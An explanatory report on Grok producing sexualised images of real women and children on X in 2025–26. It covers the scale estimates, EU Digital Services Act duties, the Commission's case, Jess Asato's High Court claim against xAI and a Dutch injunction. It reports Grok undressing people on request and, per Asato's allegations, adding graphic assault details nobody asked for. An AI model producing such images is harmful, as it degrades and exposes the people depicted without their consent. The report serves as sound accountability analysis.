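# Enforcing safety obligations on image generators built into social platforms

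## Image generators inside social platforms, and what happened on X

An embedded generator is an AI image tool built into a social platform, so that users can make or edit a picture and publish it in the same feed. A standalone generator has its own app or website, and only the user sees the output unless they share it elsewhere. Embedded generators were common by the end of 2025, and Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube had all built image or video generation into their apps. In most of these products, the user makes a picture while composing a post and then decides whether to publish it. X (formerly Twitter) has a more unusual arrangement, in which users can publicly ask the account of its chatbot, Grok, for a picture, and the account posts the picture as a public reply.

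Between late December 2025 and mid-January 2026, X users had Grok turn photos of real women and children into sexualised images. Outside analysts estimated that it produced millions of them. Within weeks, governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, Britain's through its communications regulator, Ofcom. It is still disputed whether the person who requested such an image, the company that built the generator or the platform that showed the result should be held responsible. Much of the relevant law was developed for platforms that only host what users upload.

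Nudification means editing a photo of a clothed person so that they appear naked or nearly so. Intimate image abuse is a broader term for making, sharing or threatening to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an AI-made image. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children, whether real or AI-made.

### One image, from prompt to spread

Suppose a woman posts a holiday photo on X, and a stranger replies, tagging @Grok with the instruction "Put her in a transparent bikini". Fortune (2026) reported that this instruction still worked on 6 January 2026. X's software passes the photo and the text to an image model, which replaces the clothing and keeps the face, pose and background. The model has no information about the body under the clothes, so it generates one that fits the pose and resembles its training images. The resulting image shows an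 invented body with the woman's recognisable face.

A developer can refuse the instruction before the model runs or inspect the finished picture before anyone sees it. Both are generation-side safeguards, which are measures a developer takes to stop a harmful image from being created. If neither check stops the request, the Grok account posts the picture in the same thread, where the woman's followers can see it and anyone can repost or save it. Deleting the post may not remove the image. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, found that images stayed available at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

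Like the stranger in this example, people who tag Grok on X are usually replying to someone else's post. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the post above. These figures cover every kind of request. An AI model classed at least a quarter of the messages as requests for images, so the 97.5% is only indirect evidence about edits of other people's photos. Public figures appeared in 6% of the images that Bouchaud examined separately, which suggests that most of the people in them were ordinary users or minor influencers. Several of the worst cases began when a teenager posted a photo of herself and asked Grok for a harmless edit. Other users then asked for sexualised versions in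 the same thread, and Grok produced them.

With a standalone generator, the stranger would have to save the photo, upload it to another app, save the output and post it from their own account. These steps are easy, but embedding the generator in the platform removes them all, and it supplies the victim's photo and an audience that already knows her. SpaceX, the current owner of X and Grok, sees a commercial advantage in the same integration. Its investor prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), presents Grok's connection to X as a reason to expect a larger share of AI subscriptions than standalone products could win.

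AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) describes far more explicit output, including full nudity and sexual acts, from Grok's standalone website and app than from Grok on X. Outsiders cannot count the standalone output because it is private, so every estimate of scale below concerns X, where the images were public.

### Who owns X and Grok

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, develops Grok. It bought X's parent company in March 2025, so one company owned both the platform and the generator throughout the episode. SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, then bought xAI, effective 2 February 2026, after the worst of the episode had passed. SpaceX's June 2026 prospectus places Grok, X and the group's AI computing in one "AI segment" and describes X as "a foundational distribution and data engine for the AI ecosystem". According to the prospectus, Musk is expected to hold about 82% of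 the votes after the stock offering. xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, and Musk had already said that it would stop being a separate company under SpaceX (Engadget, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, 2026).

A platform that licenses its image tool from an outside supplier can blame the supplier for weak safeguards, and the supplier can reply that it had no say over where the images went. X and xAI can hardly use either excuse because they are under common ownership, but they still argue about which legal duties apply to which activity.

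### The episode, by date

Grok produced images of this kind well before December. In May 2025 the researcher Kolina Koltai noticed that it answered requests on X such as "take off her clothes" with sexually explicit pictures, according to an NPR story that Michigan Public (2026) carried. That summer xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content to the standalone app.

On 29 December 2025, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, X gave users a tool for editing pictures already on the platform. It let them edit another person's image without publicly replying to Grok. Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini and one of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it.

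The number of images then rose fourteenfold. In their New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. They date the surge in interest to Musk's posts, and the timing fits, but the edit function was only two days old when he posted, and the two causes cannot be separated from the totals alone. On 6 January X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that a four-day surge of traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, but he did not mention the images.

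X first restricted image creation through Grok on 8 January (some outlets give 9 January), when it limited the feature to paying users. According to TechSpot, the limit stopped free users only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on the desktop site, or by pressing and holding a picture in the phone app, and nothing changed in the standalone app. A premium subscription, which lifted the limit, cost $8 a month.

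On 14 January X announced a broader set of measures:

- The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis", and this applied to paying users too, according to DW.
- Creating and editing images through the Grok account on X would remain open only to paid subscribers.
- X would geo-block the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, both through the Grok account and in the Grok tool inside X.

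Geo-blocking makes content or a feature unavailable to users in one country while leaving it available elsewhere. X said the block would apply "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", in a statement reproduced by Social Media Today. The block therefore depended on each country's law and did not apply where no law prohibited the feature.

AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing was already below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Most of the fall therefore came before the last set of measures had time to take effect. Those measures did not cover Grok's standalone app or website.

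### How many images, and of what

Outside analysts could not examine each of the more than four million images, so they measured the share of sexualised images in a sample. In two of the three cases, they then applied that share to the total.

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had produced over eleven days, and used an AI tool to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. Each sampled image represents about 231 in the full set, which gives an estimated 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children.

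Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate, which has a 95% margin of around 30,000 images either way on three million. The smaller estimate rests on only 101 images, which gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range is wide, but it does not change the overall conclusion much. The analysts also differed in what they chose to count, and this matters far more than sampling error.

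| Analysis | Period covered | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, random sample | Photorealistic people of any sex or age in sexual positions or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing; sexual fluids | 65%, about 3 million; about 23,000 appearing to show children |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
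| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, no filter by content | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53%; no estimate of a total |

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They calculated the 41% from seven days of posts and applied it to nine, which assumes that the mix was about the same on the first and last day. They call the result conservative.

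The estimates of 3 million and 1.8 million differ mostly because of whom each analysis included. CCDH's 3 million covered men, women and children. Its figure for women alone was almost two million, The Independent reported, which is close to the 1.8 million estimate. The two teams used different samples and classifiers, so their agreement gives CCDH's figure for women some support. That matters because CCDH is not a neutral party. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, but an appeal was still pending in January 2026.

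Six of the eight days in Bouchaud's study fall before the surge, and Bouchaud does not claim that the findings generalize beyond the data. The 53% figure is best read as a description of what people were already asking Grok for around the turn of the year, and it is not a sound basis for estimating totals.

None of the three measured consent. CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes edits of real photos with pictures of invented people that Grok made from text alone, and, as the news agency AFP noted in a story on SpaceDaily, CCDH did not say how many of the images lacked the consent of the people in them. The newspaper's article speaks of "nonconsensual images", but the method it describes sorts pictures by content and could not have established that either. Some users presumably asked for a bikini picture of themselves, as Musk had. So "three million sexualised images" does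 not mean three million victims, or three million cases of intimate image abuse in the legal sense, particularly since a picture of an adult in swimwear is not an intimate image under every country's law. The true number of abusive images is lower than the headline and nobody outside the company can say by how much. It would have to be lower by a very large factor to make the episode ordinary. For comparison, Conger and colleagues cite research on Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, which hosted about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. (Videos take more work than single pictures, so this is a loose comparison.)

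The figure for children needs even more care, because CCDH's category includes children who appear to be wearing swimsuits. One example is a schoolgirl's selfie that a user had Grok turn into a picture of her in a bikini. Most people would call that abusive, but whether it is legally CSAM depends on the country and the details of the picture. In England, the offence depends on whether a photograph, or an image that looks like one, is "indecent". Under US federal child pornography law, the image must show "sexually explicit conduct", and a bikini alone would not normally meet that test. Age is also hard to establish, because an AI model's guess from a face does not prove that a person is under 18, and an AI-made picture may not show a real person whose age could be checked.

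Google's Gemini model classified 2% of Bouchaud's 20,000 images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. This group may include adults, since 18-year-olds are adults in most legal systems. A manual check of the group found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of the sample, compared with CCDH's 0.5%, and Bouchaud's narrower definition and earlier dates could explain the difference. Bouchaud's report disclaims any legal assessment. AI Forensics later found more Grok-made images of people it suspected of being minors and passed them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, an organisation with official standing to flag illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act.

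Much of the public dispute over this figure comes from people describing different things. Musk responded to the reports by saying that, as far as he knew, Grok had produced "literally zero" naked images of minors (Reuters, via The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Even if that were accurate, it would not contradict CCDH's figure, because CCDH's category does not require nudity.

### Who can answer for which part

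Laws against intimate image abuse apply most directly to the users who type the instructions. When X restricted the feature to subscribers, it argued that the change would help hold abusers to account. However, the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from about 8,500 accounts, an average of just over two each, and prosecutors are poorly placed to pursue so many occasional users.

The developer decides what the model will produce, so only the developer can supply safeguards at the point of generation. Lawmakers wrote many of the relevant statutes for services that host or share content, and it is disputed whether those statutes apply to tools that create it.

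Regulators have the most tools against the platform. In some countries it has a platform duty, a legal duty to assess, reduce and respond to risks on its service. It may also have to obey removal notices, a regulator's orders to take down specific items within a set time. A platform can use hash matching on its own, comparing the digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. Its usual legal defense is intermediary immunity, a rule that protects a service from liability for content supplied by others. It is much less clear how well that rule covers a picture that the platform's own chatbot made and posted.

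Apple and Google distribute both X and Grok through their app stores, whose policies prohibit apps that undress people. They had removed similar apps from smaller developers, but as of late January 2026 they had left X and Grok in place despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other advocacy organisations, and had not replied to Engadget's questions. Their contracts with developers allow them to remove apps, so they could act within a day and without a court, though no regulator had ordered them to.

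Since February 2026, xAI has also had a parent company, SpaceX, with far more to lose than xAI had alone. SpaceX warned prospective investors about regulatory action over AI-generated images, citing an inquiry by Ireland's data protection authority as an example. The Jerusalem Post noted that it was unclear whether such action could shut all of SpaceX out of a market, including its satellite internet business, or only its AI subsidiary.

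## The view that the platform must answer for the risk

The European Commission opened a formal investigation into X over Grok on 26 January 2026. In a statement carried by EU Reporter (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission would determine whether X had met its legal obligations or had treated Europeans' rights "as collateral damage of its service". That question is about how X ran its service, and it would arise regardless of who typed the prompts or trained the model.

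People who take this view argue that a company running a large platform must look for the dangers in its service, reduce them, and answer to a regulator if it fails, even if the users and the developer broke other laws that apply to them. The most developed duty of this kind is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms.

### Why the platform

AI Forensics argues that X "chose to embed Grok on its platform", where the output became public by default. Users could get sexualised images without tricks, so X can hardly call the misuse unforeseeable. AI Forensics adds that X and xAI could coordinate because they had the same owner. A platform that licenses a generator from another company may be unable to change how the model behaves, but it can still switch the feature off.

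The platform also controls how generated material spreads. Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates media for families, warned that building Grok into X makes it easy for people to post AI-made material publicly and for it to go viral. In a risk report for the Commission, X (2025) acknowledged that its recommendations "may amplify content" and that posts stay eligible for recommendation until its systems flag them. Unlike a user or an outside developer, X can remove a post, suspend an account, block a search term or keep labelled content out of recommendations.

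Outsiders can see some of the problem, though supporters of this view sometimes say that only the platform can. Grok's account posted in public, and outsiders produced the first counts. But they could not see how many people viewed each image, how many victims complained, or what X's recommender system did with the posts.

A general duty to manage risk also spares legislators from having to foresee each new product. In February 2026 the Commission used the DSA to challenge TikTok's infinite scroll. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reported Virkkunen's statement that the law makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users". The Commission has since applied the same duty to illegal goods on the shopping site Temu and scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) extended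 this argument to Grok in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asking, as an EU ban on nudification tools took effect in December, whether Europe needs more AI regulation or should enforce the rules it already has.

Another advantage, which supporters mention less often, is that the duty to manage risk applies whether Grok or the user counts as the image's author, because it covers a service's design, its functioning and how people use it. Liability for a particular image, by contrast, can depend on who supplied it, because the DSA exempts hosts only for content that comes from others. But the duty offers little to the woman in the holiday photo. A fine does not compensate her, and AI Forensics concluded in January 2026 that victims had "no clear path to remedy".

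### What Articles 34 and 35 require

These duties apply only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as "very large". The Commission designated X on 25 April 2023, and X now reports about 115 million monthly users in the EU. For these platforms, the law works in four steps.

1. **Identify the risks.** Article 34(1) covers risks from "the design or functioning of their service and its related systems", and from the way people use the service. It names four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children or a person's well-being. Article 34(2) lists things the platform must consider along the way, including its recommender system, content moderation and terms of use.
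2. **Assess risky features before launch.** A platform may not wait for its annual review if a new function is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. It must assess the function before deploying it.
3. **Reduce the risks.** Article 35(1) calls for reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. A platform can redesign a feature, change its rules, strengthen moderation, or test and adapt its algorithms. For an embedded generator, that might mean keeping output private by default or refusing to edit photos that other people posted.
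4. **Report every year.** The platform sends its assessment to the Commission and publishes a version of it.

The maximum fine is 6% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker noted that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion. The Commission can also impose periodic penalty payments on a company that does not correct a breach.

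Article 34 concerns systemic risks, so a single abusive picture would not normally show a breach, and a platform can meet its duty and still carry some illegal posts. The Commission has to show that the company did not look properly for a risk, or did too little about it.

### Whether Grok falls within X's duty

X is a designated platform and Grok is not, so the duty applies to Grok only through X. Lawyers have proposed that it could apply either because Grok on X is part of X's service or because Grok is one of the "related systems" in Article 34.

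*Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026) analysed the second route twelve days before the Commission opened its case. The DSA does not define "related system", but the term expressly includes algorithmic systems, and a chatbot is plainly one. Under recital 84, part of the law's explanatory preamble, platforms should focus on any system that may contribute to the risks. Recital 118 of the EU's AI Act supports the same reading by placing AI models embedded in very large platforms under the DSA's risk rules.

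Grok's integration into X fits this reading. Grok has its own tab and account on X, and when xAI bought X, Musk announced that the two companies would combine their "data, models, compute, distribution and talent". Yaşar argues that if Grok is a related system, X has to examine the image model as well as the posts, and its mitigation may have to include safeguards inside the model. The platform's duty would then cover much of the developer's work.

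Yaşar also gives reasons for doubt. Legislators wrote the DSA mainly for companies that carry other people's content, and material that a platform generates itself "does not sit comfortably within this framework". Providers of the most powerful AI models also have risk duties under the AI Act. Recital 118, which is meant to prevent duplication, presumes that those duties are met for an embedded model unless it poses significant risks that the DSA does not cover. Nobody yet knows how the two sets of rules will work together in practice.

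Vergnolle reached a firmer conclusion in a forthcoming study of the legal and technical links between X and Grok. Grok, which comes in three variants, is either part of X's own service or a related system, and X should have assessed it in either case. That seems the better reading for Grok inside X, because otherwise a platform could remove any feature from the scope of Article 34 by having a sister company build it. The Commission has not ruled on the point, but when it opened its case it referred to "the deployment of Grok's functionalities into X", which describes something X did and is consistent with either classification.

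Neither route clearly covers Grok's standalone website and app, where AI Forensics found the more explicit material. The group warned that pressure on X could leave the same capabilities available there. The Commission can extend the law to a standalone chatbot, as it did when it designated ChatGPT a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, but Grok may be too small. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users in late 2025. If that figure is worldwide, more than half of those users would have to be in the EU for Grok to qualify.

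### What X told the Commission about its risks

Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. The omission from the first report means little, because X submitted it in 2023 and began deploying Grok in 2024. The omission from the third is harder to excuse, because that report covers July 2024 to June 2025, when Grok was already producing images on X and, by May 2025, undressing women on request.

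X did consider generative AI in the third report, but described it as a risk from outside the platform. It wrote that the "general uptake in use of GenAI" had made illegal AI-made content more likely, and that such content "may then be disseminated on our Platform". X also promised to enforce its rules on AI-made content however it was created, so it would be difficult for X to argue now that Grok's images were outside its responsibilities.

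Vergnolle also criticises how X handled the risk of CSAM, which X classed as a "low risk item". That label describes the risk X estimated would remain after accounting for the strength of its safeguards. Without safeguards, X rated the risk as high.

X rated the risks of CSAM and gender-based violence, which includes non-consensual nudity, as high before safeguards. After safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as medium for gender-based violence but lower for CSAM. The ratings differed because X graded its own safeguards as "managed" for CSAM and "defined", a weaker grade, for gender-based violence. With the weaker grade, X's method would have put CSAM at medium as well. The lower CSAM rating therefore depended on one judgment X made about its own safeguards, and the published version omits figures needed to check that judgment, such as the number of accounts X suspended.

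The safeguards X listed against CSAM included hash matching, reports to an American child-protection centre and scanning tools that the public version describes only in part. Hash matching would miss a picture that Grok had just made. X graded its safeguards against non-consensual nudity lower because, it admitted, it had "no proactive enforcement". X had therefore told the Commission, months before the episode, that it did not search for the kind of abuse Grok would produce in bulk.

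Vergnolle also criticizes X's approach to child protection and the staffing of Grok's safety team. X's reports on protecting minors deal mostly with checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform, which leaves out children whose photos other people alter. According to internal documents cited in the article, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Vergnolle is less careful about scale, and treats all of CCDH's estimated 23,000 images of children as CSAM.

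An annual report covering the year to June 2025 could not have assessed the photo-editing tool that X launched that December. The duty to assess a risky function before launch exists for such cases. X told the Commission that it had a process for these assessments and that all its products went through safety checks before deployment. Either the process did not treat the December tool as critical, or it did and X launched the tool without adequate safeguards. X's public documents do not show which happened, and the Commission is investigating this among other matters.

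### The Commission's case against X over Grok

To protect the evidence, the European Commission extended an earlier order on 8 January 2026, requiring X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January. The investigation, announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of deploying Grok, and whether it prepared and sent the Commission a special risk report on Grok's functions before launching them. The Commission added that the risks "seem to have materialised".

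The Commission's wording refers to a special report that was due before deployment. Some legal summaries, including SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) and Bellissens's *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (2026), instead describe it as a report the Commission has now asked X to write. The difference matters to the case because X cannot fix a failure to assess a feature in advance by writing the assessment afterwards.

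EUbusiness reported that the Commission promised to investigate "as a matter of priority" and said that opening the case did not prejudge the outcome. The next day, Virkkunen told Euronews that platforms had "very clear obligations" on illegal content (Armangau and Mc Mahon, 2026, *Virkkunen warns X of 'clear obligations' amid EU investigation into Grok*).

The next formal step would be preliminary findings, in which the European Commission sets out the breaches it believes it has found and the company can reply. The Commission does not appear to have issued any on Grok. Its public enforcement log, updated on 6 November 2026, lists no preliminary findings, interim measures or fine over Grok, and Vergnolle still described the outcome as undecided on 3 December.

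Ten months without preliminary findings is not unusual. The table compares the Grok case with the three cases that had ended in fines by November and a case against Meta that reached preliminary findings in December.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency and deceptive design | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million, December 2025 |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million, July 2026 |
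| Meta, scam advertisements | April 2024 | December 2026 | None so far |
| Temu | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, May 2026 |
| X, Grok | January 2026 | None so far | None so far |

X's earlier case is easy to confuse with this one, especially because both made news in the same year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan for correcting the last two. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) does not mention Grok's images, and accepting the plan resolved nothing about them.

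Other parts of the 2023 investigation are still open. When the Commission announced the fine, it said it was still investigating illegal content and information manipulation on X, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. In January 2026 it extended the 2023 proceedings to all the systemic risks of X's recommender system, including the planned switch to one based on Grok. The recommender chooses which posts people see. It plays no part in making images, but it could affect how widely they spread.

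### Who checks a platform's assessment of itself

Article 34 requires a company to examine its own product, and the company has an interest in finding few problems. Vergnolle argues that a self-assessment is of limited use if a platform can decide arbitrarily which services to include. X's reports support both objections. X left out the feature that caused the trouble, and it graded its own safeguards in the areas it did examine.

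Defenders of the DSA reply that although the platform writes its own risk assessment, the law determines what it must cover and the Commission can punish a bad one. In May 2026, the Commission fined Temu for an inadequate 2024 risk assessment. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Temu for relying on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. Temu had also not properly examined how its recommender system and influencer promotions could spread illegal goods, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA*.

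X did much the same when it wrote about generative AI as a general trend and did not assess the generator it had built into its own service. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), another law firm's analysis, concludes that assessments must be based on evidence, specific to the platform and robust about how its design may contribute to harm. X's third report would probably fall short of that standard on Grok, though the Commission has not yet said so.

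Meta's case is similar to Temu's. On 3 December 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission faulted Meta's assessment of scam advertisements, including those that use AI-made images of public figures. The risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports, and the Commission believes Meta failed to learn from them. Meta can still contest the preliminary findings.

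The reply is good on the law but much weaker on timing. The Commission fined Temu in 2026 for an assessment dated 2024, and accepted its plan to fix the problems only that October. Most of Grok's sexualised images appeared within about two weeks. A penalty that comes two years later can protect people only if companies expect it and act beforehand, which X evidently did not. Vergnolle sees the Grok case as a test of whether companies will act in advance, at a time when the US government is pressing the EU to enforce the DSA less.

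The Commission can act faster when it wants to. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case over TikTok Lite, a slimmed-down version of the app, and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the disputed functions within two days. The Commission opened its Grok case twelve days after X had announced its main restrictions, so there was less left to suspend. However, AI Forensics found that Grok could still generate sexualised images of individuals on 20 January.

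Vergnolle proposes that the Commission use this case to define a "related system" and rule that platforms may not leave out integrated services. That would close the gap in scope without new legislation, but it would not make a company's grading of its own safeguards more reliable. For that, regulators need information from outside the company. The July plan in the transparency case may help, since it commits X to giving eligible researchers free access to public data and letting them scrape it. X must carry out the plan by about mid-January 2027, and an independent auditor is then due to check the result. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, judged those audit arrangements insufficient, but the Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points that X must take into account.

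## The view that the developer must prevent the image from being made

A duty on platforms covers Grok only on X and may not reach its standalone website and app. A duty on the developer would cover all three, because xAI supplies the generator for each. Supporters of a developer duty argue that a company should make an image generator hard to abuse before releasing it, and should answer to victims if it does not.

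### Why start with the developer

Suppose the stranger who found the woman's holiday photo makes the picture in Grok's own app and never posts it. No platform has anything to remove, but the stranger still has a sexual image with her face on it, and can threaten her with it or publish it years later, while she has no way of knowing that it exists. On this view, the harm is done when the image is made, and publication would only make it worse. William Malcolm, an executive director at the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, similarly said that losing control of personal data in this way "can cause immediate and significant harm" (ICO, 2026).

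Nobody can tell in advance which private pictures will become public, and by the time one does, deleting it may come too late. The case for prevention therefore largely holds even if, as a sceptic could argue, a picture nobody else sees does little harm to someone who never learns of it.

Prevention depends on the developer, who chooses the training data, writes the model's standing instructions and decides which requests to refuse. (Developers have much less control over models they release for download, because users can strip out the safeguards. But Grok's image tool is an online service, and xAI can change it whenever it likes.)

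Image generators are usually compared to a defective car or a building without fire exits. A manufacturer that sells a car with faulty brakes is responsible for a crash even though somebody else was driving. But the driver did not want to crash, whereas many of Grok's users wanted exactly the pictures they got. The building is a closer match. An arsonist is to blame for a fire, but an architect who left out the fire exits is also at fault, because fires are foreseeable. Brakes and fire exits have to meet published standards, which help a court decide whether a design was at fault, but image generators had no such standard in January 2026.

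### Jess Asato's claim

Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, filed a claim against xAI at the High Court in London on 3 June 2026. Earlier deepfake cases mostly targeted the people who made or shared the images, according to The Next Web's *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, but Asato sued the developer. Her solicitor, Ravi Naik, said that xAI's design decisions "should carry legal consequences", as quoted in The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

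JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) gives the fullest public account of Asato's pleaded case. On 6 January, Asato publicly condemned the use of AI to strip women without their consent. From about 11 January, X users had Grok make sexualised images of her. Two or three days earlier, X had begun allowing only paying users to request images from the Grok account, but this evidently did not protect her. On 12 January, she posted that she had not consented.

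Some of the images showed Asato in a bikini. The most serious example is a video, made from a television interview she had given, in which a group of men assault her. Asato alleges that it contains details no user requested, such as the men pulling up her clothing. This allegation is important to the case for developer responsibility because xAI can at least argue that the user was the author if Grok only carried out instructions, but that argument does not work for sexual content that Grok added unprompted.

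Asato traces the images to choices xAI made. Her lawyers cite Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. They say the prompt instructed Grok to refuse help with crime but also to "assume good intent", and placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". They also allege that xAI had weakened earlier safety filters. No court has tested these allegations.

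Her claim has two legal grounds, neither of which is product liability, despite the comparison with cars. The first is misuse of private information, a civil wrong in English law. A claimant must show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, and the court then weighs that against the other side's freedom of expression. The second is data protection law. Asato relies on five articles of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation:

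- Article 5 sets out basic principles, including fairness and accuracy.
- Article 6 requires a lawful basis for using personal data.
- Article 9 gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as data about a person's sex life.
- Article 21 gives people a right to object to some uses of their data.
- Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into the design of their systems.

These duties fall mainly on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. Asato names xAI as controller for Grok's design, training and instructions, and for the images it published. Article 25 fits her argument best, because a controller can breach it through poor design, whatever a particular user typed.

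She wants damages and a declaration that xAI acted unlawfully. On 28 July she also asked for a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The order would require xAI to delete every copy of the images and to put in place "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok cannot generate images of her or train on her data.

The order could be awkward to carry out, because Grok would have to recognise Asato to refuse edits of her in particular, and xAI might then need to keep data about her face. It would be simpler to refuse such edits of anyone. An order protecting one MP could therefore lead to a general safeguard that the court had not required.

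### xAI's defence

xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC (SpaceXSI), denies liability in a written defence dated 29 October. Reuters described the defence in a story carried as Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026). The company said it had removed the images of Asato that broke its terms, including the assault video. It argued that reasonable viewers would understand the remaining images to be "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible", so she could not reasonably expect privacy in them. On data protection, one of its arguments was that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It also said she was not entitled to the order.

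The privacy argument has some force, because the body in such a picture is invented and the picture discloses no fact about her. Slaughter and May (2026) noted that English courts have not yet decided how misuse of private information applies to the output of generative AI. But the argument is weaker for a convincing picture of a woman in a bikini than for an absurd one. It also assumes that the injury comes from deceiving viewers, whereas Asato complains of degradation, which does not depend on anyone being fooled.

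The point about prompts is weaker, because Asato's case concerns how xAI built and instructed the model, and a user's wording does not determine who was responsible for that. In her response to the defence, Asato said the company admits that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details" and published the results from an account it controls. If she describes the defence fairly, xAI will find it hard to attribute the added details to users.

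The High Court has not ruled on Asato's claim. Slaughter and May thought a win for her could push developers to add safeguards before release and could lead to liability for other wrongs. The Next Web wrote that a loss would confirm that only the user is responsible, which seems too strong. She could lose because the court decides that fictitious images fall outside this particular privacy wrong, and developers would still face data protection law and the newer criminal offences.

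### The Amsterdam order

A Dutch court has already ordered xAI to prevent such images. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that combats online sexual abuse, applied for urgent relief on 19 February 2026 against xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company, which runs the platform in Europe. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), issued on 26 March, granted the bans Offlimits sought, with one territorial limit. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, described it as the first binding European injunction against an AI image generator over non-consensual sexualised content.

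The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims and had already solved the problem. In a letter of 6 March, their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still permitted CSAM or non-consensual intimate images of real people. They repeated this on 9 March. The same day, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented.

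The judge also found that the companies' statements were inconsistent. They said Grok could not generate CSAM, but also that a 100% guarantee was technically impossible. They had not tested prompts giving a child's age, because such prompts are prohibited. Their January measures covered Grok in X and the website, but apparently not the standalone app.

The companies had some grounds for complaint, because they had asked Offlimits for its exact prompts and received examples only the day before the hearing. They said that Grok in X refused when they repeated the prompts. The judge did not think this removed the doubt. The judge's findings in these interim proceedings were provisional, and in practice the companies had to show that their safeguards worked.

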